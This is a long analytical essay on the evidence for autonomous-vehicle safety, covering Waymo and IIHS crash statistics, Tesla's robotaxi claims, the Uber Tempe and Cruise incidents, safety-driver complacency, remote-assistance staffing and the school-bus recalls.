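The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. If an update last week introduced a serious fault, nearly all the evidence would come from cars without it. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so quickly, that smaller subsets of the data give less certain answers, and that researchers routinely group different versions of safety systems such as automatic braking. These arguments are reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but somebody deciding whether to allow the newest release needs evidence about that release.

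A quarter's driving is too little to show whether a software update has made serious crashes more common. At the overall rate of three in 271 million miles, Waymo would expect about 0.6 of them in the 50.7 million miles it drove between April and June. If an update made them five times as common, it would expect about 2.8, and there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none. Injury crashes are more useful because the fleet has two or three a week. A release that doubled them would probably stand out within a month or two if the whole fleet was running it. A fleet a tenth of the size would need ten times as long.

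Pooling also makes it harder to see whether the cars are improving, which supporters of permissionless iteration most need to show. Comparing Waymo's two updates gives about 27 injury crashes between April and June, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 over all its earlier driving. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in ten, and late reports could still raise the newer figure. The cars have probably become somewhat safer, but these totals are not enough to establish it.

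### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published a separate comparison in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It adjusted for under-reporting by removing the driverless crashes that would have been missing from police records if ordinary people had been driving, rather than by estimating how many human crashes were missing from those records.

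The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports on all companies' automated cars, from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded those that happened off public roads, occurred while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of those, 89 involved Waymo, and 64 of the 89 happened with no driver in the car.

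| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
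| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, because many were contacts that a human driver would have ignored. Counting only the 25 definite cases would give 0.5. But only badly wrong judgements would reverse the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate at about 203 crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they removed at this step.

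The Austin result is too imprecise to show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. They had two crashes, about as many as human drivers would have had over the same distance. That count is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

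San Francisco is one of Waymo's best cities in the company's own figures but one of its worst in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. The study compared Waymo's cars, which mostly stayed inside the city, with human drivers across a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Human drivers in that area had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, against Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9, so much of the gap probably comes from location. In Phoenix, the same correction raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though that result is based on only five crashes.

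The study's results for cyclists are less reassuring. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with them, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Federal rules may inflate the count because they make companies report even trivial contacts with cyclists. Waymo's newer injury data is much stronger evidence, with nine crashes where 65 were expected.

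IIHS has no stake in Waymo's reputation, so its agreement on the main result is valuable. But Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage, so the IIHS analysis is not a fully independent check.

### Where the crash reports come from

Both comparisons rely on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It currently applies to 106 named companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). They must report a crash if the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

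A company must report a self-driving car's crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, opens an airbag, involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It must report a less serious crash the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its car did the striking. Before June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, so a fall in reports after that date is not evidence of better driving.

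Companies do not have to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but without such figures nobody can calculate another firm's crash rate. Cruise, for example, had 32 police-reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco in the IIHS data. Its crash rate was lower than the local human rate only if its cars drove more than about 13 million driverless miles there.

Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles each month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it was not designed for comparing companies. It also said it can demand mileage when it investigates a company. That describes the order's purpose fairly, but some defects make ordinary crashes more frequent without making any single crash look strange,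 and an investigator may miss those without knowing how far the cars have driven.

The current system also takes a lot of work to use. Three researchers had to read hundreds of accounts, many partly redacted, to classify the crashes up to 2024. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports a year on driverless systems. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

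### Tesla's 380,000 miles

Tesla has claimed 380,000 miles of unsupervised driving without a "notable" incident. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin, where Waymo's earlier benchmark for human drivers was 3.35 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.27 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, and would have none about 28% of the time. The newer benchmark of 3.25 raises this to 29%. A car no safer than an average human driver would therefore match Tesla's claimed record fairly often.

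Its value also depends on what "notable" means. The table uses the human rates for Austin from Waymo and from Teoh and colleagues.

| If "notable" means | Human crashes per million miles | Chance that human-level driving has none in 380,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crash that the police record | 3.48 | 27% |
| A crash with any injury | 3.25 | 29% |
| A crash that opens an airbag | 2.32 | 41% |
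| A crash with a serious injury or death | 0.17 | 94% |

Under the last definition, the clean record is almost no evidence of safety. Even under the injury definition, Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to meet the zero-failure rule. Waymo's benchmark also reflects the streets that Waymo uses, and a clean record would be even more likely on an easier route. Companies can also choose when to announce their mileage, which gives them a reason to wait for a good run.

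Two injury crashes in 2 million miles would be much better evidence of safety than the short record with none. Human drivers would average 6.5 injury crashes over that distance and would have two or fewer only about 4% of the time. To make this calculation, outsiders need Tesla's unsupervised mileage and all injury crashes over the same period, both reported separately from driving with a human supervisor.

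### Deaths

Koopman and David Zipper, a writer on transport policy, have argued that Waymo's record is too short to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

Waymo's 271 million miles nearly match the 272 million that the zero-failure rule requires, but the rule applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of waiting vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car was killed. The crash should count even though the Waymo wasn't at fault, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, and removing blameless crashes from only one side would bias the comparison.

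The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets, and the IIHS data allows a closer one. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, counting each vehicle separately, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so it should have had between one and three fatal crashes.

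| Waymo's fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

One fatal crash would be fairly good evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, while three would be weak evidence. The critics are therefore right that the deaths alone do not show whether the cars are less deadly, but the data on serious injuries is also relevant. On these figures, about one in ten human crashes with serious injury or death would be fatal. For Waymo's cars to be as deadly as human drivers, at least two-thirds of their crashes with serious injury or death would have to be fatal, even at the top of the interval calculated earlier. That could happen if the software had a rare and unusually violent way of failing, but nothing in the injury data suggests that it does. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though how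 many fewer is very uncertain.

Waymo also argues that its cars remove some of the main causes of fatal crashes, since they have no drunk or distracted driver and are designed to keep to the speed limit. In addition, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful support, but Waymo ran the test itself, and only in simulation.

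### Which humans, and which miles

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend this average as a straightforward measure of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". A city might reasonably want driverless cars to match sober drivers instead, since it already prosecutes people for driving drunk.

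No good data exists on how many miles sober drivers cover, so that benchmark can only be approximated. If careful, sober driving would prevent half of all human injury crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 64% lower than the benchmark. For deaths, a stricter benchmark makes safety harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Excluding those crashes would lower the human death rate to about 0.65 per 100 million miles and raise the zero-failure requirement to roughly 460 million miles.

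Waymo's cars are newer than average, which might also explain their lower crash rate. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain very little of the difference.

Empty cars matter more, because no one was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS studied, so fewer people could be hurt. This does not explain most of the 82% reduction in injury crashes, since airbag crashes fell by the same percentage and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. But the size of the reduction also depends on which miles are counted. If half of a taxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger. The reduction in injury crashes per passenger trip would then be about 64%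 compared with people driving themselves, and larger compared with human-driven taxis, which also drive around empty.

In response to worries about extra traffic, Waymo says its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by over 80%. That threshold is oddly pessimistic, because if each Waymo mile has 18% as many injury crashes as a human mile, more than five Waymo miles would have to replace each human mile before injuries rose. The more realistic danger, which Koopman raised, is that the taxis draw people away from buses and trains.

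### What one company's record can show

The RAND model of the harm from waiting assumed a car that was already safer than the average driver. Waymo's record shows that such a car exists for ordinary streets in several warm American cities. It is therefore hard to defend keeping the service off those streets until Waymo proves that its cars also have a lower death rate, because that proof can come only from more driving, and human drivers would cause more injuries in the meantime than Waymo's cars would.

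Waymo's crash record is much weaker support for deploying early in order to learn. A study published in 2017, which Teoh and colleagues cite, found that the Google project that became Waymo already had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers when test drivers still sat in the cars. The newest IIHS figure is 68% fewer. The methods differ, and the later cars handled more places without anyone to intervene, so keeping the rate low was an achievement. But the comparison gives no evidence that Waymo began with dangerous driverless cars and made them safe by practising on the public. We also can't tell from its record what the company learned in public and what it learned through simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving.

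Judging early deployment only by Waymo, which is still operating and chooses to publish its mileage, would make the approach look safer than it was. Uber ended its own programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Tesla or a new entrant also cannot use Waymo's crash rate as evidence that its own cars are safe.

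Waymo's slow start is perhaps the most useful part of the record for both sides. By the end of 2022, its cars had driven fewer than a million driverless miles, mostly in Phoenix, where human drivers would have had about two injury crashes over the same distance. Crash statistics from so few miles could not have proved the cars safe, so the decision to remove the driver had to rest on other evidence. If that evidence had been wrong and the cars had been five times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about nine injury crashes. Cars that dangerous would have had more than 900 over the distance the fleet drove between April and June 2026.

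## Human supervision while the system is still learning

A small fleet's crash record is not enough to show that its cars are safe, so a city that allows learning cars onto its streets early relies largely on people to catch the cars' mistakes. An attentive safety driver probably prevents many crashes. But people monitor less reliably as failures become rarer, and some failures leave them no time to react. Remote staff can rescue a stuck car but can rarely stop one that is about to hit somebody.

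### Four kinds of supervision

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to act | What the person can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety driver | The road itself | Often only a few seconds | Brake, steer or switch the system off |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | The road itself | The same few seconds | Usually order a stop or call for help, with no wheel or pedals |
| Remote assistance | Camera images, usually after the car sends a request | Minutes, if the car has stopped somewhere safe | Answer a question or suggest a route, while the car does the driving |
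| Remote driving | Camera images that arrive over a mobile network with a delay | Seconds once the car is moving, minus the delay | Steer, accelerate and brake |

Remote assistance works only if the car's software detects that it has a problem. If the software makes an error with high confidence, it doesn't request help. Remote driving gives a person more control but a worse view. If the images arrive half a second late, a car moves about 7 feet at 9 mph, or 33 feet at 45 mph, before the operator sees what was in front of it.

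### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, had one safety driver, whom Uber called an operator. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

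| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
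| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no known direction. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

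The engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They expected the software to check the hazard during that second, or the operator to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking the engineers permitted could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

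Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along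 with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber's own practices made this kind of lapse likely. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no dedicated safety manager. After the fatal crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber could have taken at least the first two of these measures before the crash.

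### Why better software makes watching harder

Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. After long runs without trouble, people learn that they can look away. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and concludes from several decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when it rarely fails.

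People miss far more targets when targets are rare, even in short experiments. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues at Harvard asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

People also miss more of a system's failures when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which NTSB cites, volunteers carried out two manual tasks while a computer monitored a set of gauges for faults. They noticed only about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the computer caught nearly all of its failures. This supports having two people in a test car, one to watch the road and one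 to take notes, though the experiment was much shorter than a night shift.

A person who notices a failure still needs time to act. A 2019 review of 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators, found that people took a little under three seconds on average to take over after an automated car signaled them to. In the Uber crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A safety driver who is already watching can react faster than the review's average, but has to notice the danger without an alarm.

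A safety driver's complacency can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its safety driver misses 5% of these errors, so one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and misses 30% of them. One error now goes uncorrected about every 33,000 miles, which makes the supervised car only 1.7 times as safe as before, even though the software is ten times better. The driver is still useful, since without her there would be an uncorrected error every 10,000 miles.

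Waymo's cars in California had one disengagement (a switch from automated to manual control) every 9,793 miles, according to Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*. At 25 mph, a safety driver would wait nearly 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, between disengagements. Waymo objects that the figure is not a useful measure of performance because it includes new test vehicles and new driving conditions. Its established cars may well need a driver even less often, which would make supervising them even more tedious.

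Owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance have the same difficulty, and no employer checks on them. NTSB (2026) examined crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving partial automation, and found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before either crash. Drunk driving was among the safety issues, so boredom alone does not explain these crashes, but the agency also criticised the limits of the systems meant to monitor drivers' attention.

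### Evidence that safety drivers prevent crashes

The strongest evidence comes from a 2020 Waymo paper about its driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. Over 6.1 million miles, the cars had 18 collisions and minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over, and predicted another 29. The drivers therefore seem to have prevented about three-fifths of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. Waymo ran the simulations itself and had to assume how other road users would have reacted, but the result does show that professional drivers can catch very rare errors. It also means that the low crash rate of Google's early test cars was partly due to the test drivers aboard.

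Taking over can also go wrong. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, classified crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In ten sideswipes, a car with a safety driver aboard hit another vehicle travelling in the same direction. In eight of these, the driver had already deliberately switched off the automation. Some of these drivers may have acted too late, and others may have steered into the other vehicle. Takeovers that prevented a crash don't appear in crash reports, so these counts can't show how often taking over helps.

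### Avride's crashes with a driver in the seat

Avride, which develops automated cars and offers rides through Uber in Dallas, has had repeated crashes despite using safety drivers. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator in the driver's seat. The crashes allegedly caused one minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving ones, and hitting objects that stuck out into the lane. The regulator suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

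Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, according to The Machine Record, a register of robot and AI incidents. That may be true, but outsiders would need the mileage to check it.

In August, Avride recalled the software on all 223 of its vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026) says that the system could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", sometimes so suddenly that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene". Avride had released three updates between January and March that restricted these manoeuvres, and the last reached every car by 27 April, before the investigation opened. Another update in July added a warning for the operator when a collision is likely.

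The filing is unusually useful because Avride says its own human safeguard could not work for this fault. But that explanation covers only sudden sideways movements. Operators also failed to brake for stopped vehicles ahead, which are often visible for several seconds, and the recall does not explain why. They may have trusted the software to slow down until it was too late. If Avride published the records of near misses and disengagements it reviewed before the recall, outsiders could see how many crashes its operators had prevented as well as the ones they had not.

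### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor aboard, usually in the front passenger seat. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's federal reports of 17 crashes and minor contacts, all with a monitor present. In eight of them, another road user ran into the Tesla or caused the contact, and monitors could have done little about most of these. In seven more, the automated system was driving when the car touched something, including a dog that ran into its path. The system also reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph and clipped a parked tow truck at 4 mph. Despite the low speeds in these two cases, the monitor either did not see the problem or could not stop the car in time.

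Remote operators were driving in the other two crashes, while a person watched from inside each car. In July 2025, one operator took control of a stationary car and drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.

Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary based on the federal data, counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them up to September. The driverless cars had 3 crashes a month from May to July, 9 in August and 6 in September. The increase could reflect a growing fleet. Motorhead puts the driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles but gives no distance for the monitored cars, so the two counts cannot show whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous.

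Motorhead also counts five crashes, including the two above, in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes one from May 2026. An operator helping a car that had stopped on a dead-end road drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that end without one. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

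Waymo does not let its remote staff drive in normal service. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company said its staff give guidance that the car can accept or reject. Specially trained staff can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo said nobody had used this function outside training. Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Under this policy, however, a stuck car may block a road until somebody reaches it.

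Tesla has since introduced a car that passengers cannot steer or brake, even if they see a collision coming. The Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in about two months. That count is weak evidence about the car's safety without the mileage and the cause of each crash.

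### Remote assistance as a queue

Remote staff handle cars' help requests from a queue. A company needs far fewer staff than cars because each car seldom requests help, and different cars usually request it at different times. Problems start when one event causes many cars to request help at once.

Suppose a company has 600 cars in a city. Each asks for help about once an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer, so ten staff are busy on average:

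average number of busy staff = 600 cars × 1 request per hour × 1/60 hour = 10

If the requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once only about 0.2% of the time, so 20 staff seem ample.

Then a power cut hits a third of the city, where 200 of the cars are driving. Each car now reaches a dark junction after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation before it continues. Even if the 20 staff ignore the rest of the fleet, they can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 200 cars gets an answer once every ten minutes and stands still for eight of them. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave each car stationary for three minutes out of every five. To keep waits short, the company would need about 67 people for these 200 cars alone.

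A surge like this overloaded Waymo's remote staff on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. As Moe and Andrews recount in Issues in Science and Technology, the cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but still sent remote staff requests for confirmation. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 cars in person. Most of the cars evidently got moving again without being retrieved, but not before they had blocked junctions and main roads and delayed emergency crews. One 911 dispatcher trying to reach Waymo spent nearly an hour on hold.

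Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when streets must stay clear and mobile networks may fail. Moe and Andrews suggest that policymakers could require minimum staffing ratios or backup capacity for emergencies. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants federal training and certification rules for remote staff. She and Koopman also favour additional permits for large fleets.

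A staffing ratio would help only if regulators based it on the worst hour, not the average one. Paying dozens of people to wait for a rare emergency is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to make the cars send fewer requests instead. In the example, if the cars could cross four out of five dark junctions without confirmation, each would send a request once every ten minutes, and the original 20 staff could just about keep up with the 200 cars. But a car that sends fewer requests will also make some mistakes that a person would have caught, so engineers would need to test how well it handles dark junctions before removing the request.

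## Crash reporting, recalls and software fixes after a failure

Supervisors miss some failures, so the case for deploying early also depends on how well companies correct them. Driverless car companies can send out new software within weeks, but they and their regulators have taken much longer to find out whether it solved the problem.

### From a failure to a checked repair

A driverless car records what its sensors detected and what its software decided, so the company usually has the first full account of a failure. NHTSA's Standing General Order does not require companies to report a dangerous manoeuvre in which the car hits nobody, so the regulator may learn of one from the news.

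NHTSA can then open a preliminary evaluation and demand records from the company. Anyone can also petition it to investigate a suspected defect. If the company or the regulator concludes that a safety defect exists, the company must file a recall. A software recall rarely requires taking the vehicle to a garage, and the company has often installed the new software before it files the recall, as Avride had with most of its changes. NHTSA does not approve the update in advance, but it can open a recall query if it later doubts that the repair worked.

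### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi, as programmed, tried to pull out of traffic. It drove about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

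Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent reported that a camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. The firm judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm reported in January 2024 that over 100 employees knew about the dragging, which the car had missed, before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let officials see for themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that a bad internet connection probably stopped officials in some meetings from seeing the dragging clearly, or at all, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when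 the car first stopped. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had planned to deceive officials in the meetings. Cruise paid for Quinn Emanuel's report, so the more charitable conclusions deserve some caution. In a later agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

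The California department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later.

In early November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with the same fault would have had about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven.

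The penalties came to about $2.1 million: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise's owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on the company, so the fines alone would hardly have changed General Motors' behaviour. Losing the permits did far more harm. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service.

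Cruise had the software fix ready about five weeks after the crash. It might have kept its permits if it had described how its car dragged the pedestrian when it spoke to regulators the morning after the crash, since another driver had started the collision. California could act quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, while NHTSA had no permit to suspend.

### Waymo and the school buses

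American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. By December 2025, Atlanta's public schools had counted six times since May that Waymo's cars had failed to do so, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The Austin school district recorded 19 such incidents from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. None of these incidents caused a crash. Austin could count them because all 519 of its buses had cameras, installed to catch human drivers.

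NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a Waymo car came out of a side street and drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "media reports", rather than anything Waymo had filed, as the prompt for the evaluation.

Waymo gave its own account in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that stop a car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on, because the software treated them as being in the bus's way. The features had not caused this problem before the release, so the update had created the fault and spread it through the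 fleet.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating why such events had become more frequent. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed the fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

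Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained that five of the 19 violations by Waymo cars came after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Waymo had only begun installing the repair that day, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The five violations are better evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early than that the repair failed.

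The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would agree. Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23 and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case from 12 January in which an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other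 vehicles also passed the bus.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars the company owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. According to the filing, "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

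Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny, whose *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes both the filing and the reply, could not check that claim. The article also notes that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. NHTSA can use a query to seek a new or wider recall, or close it without further action.

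The repair may have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it. Suppose a fault causes ten incidents a month for two months, and a partial repair then cuts this to three a month for eight school months. That makes 20 incidents before the repair and 24 after it, although the monthly rate fell by 70%. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the actual figures.

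Austin's school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025, then four more in the roughly seven school weeks between the end of the repair and late January. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in twenty, so the November update probably helped but did not solve the problem.

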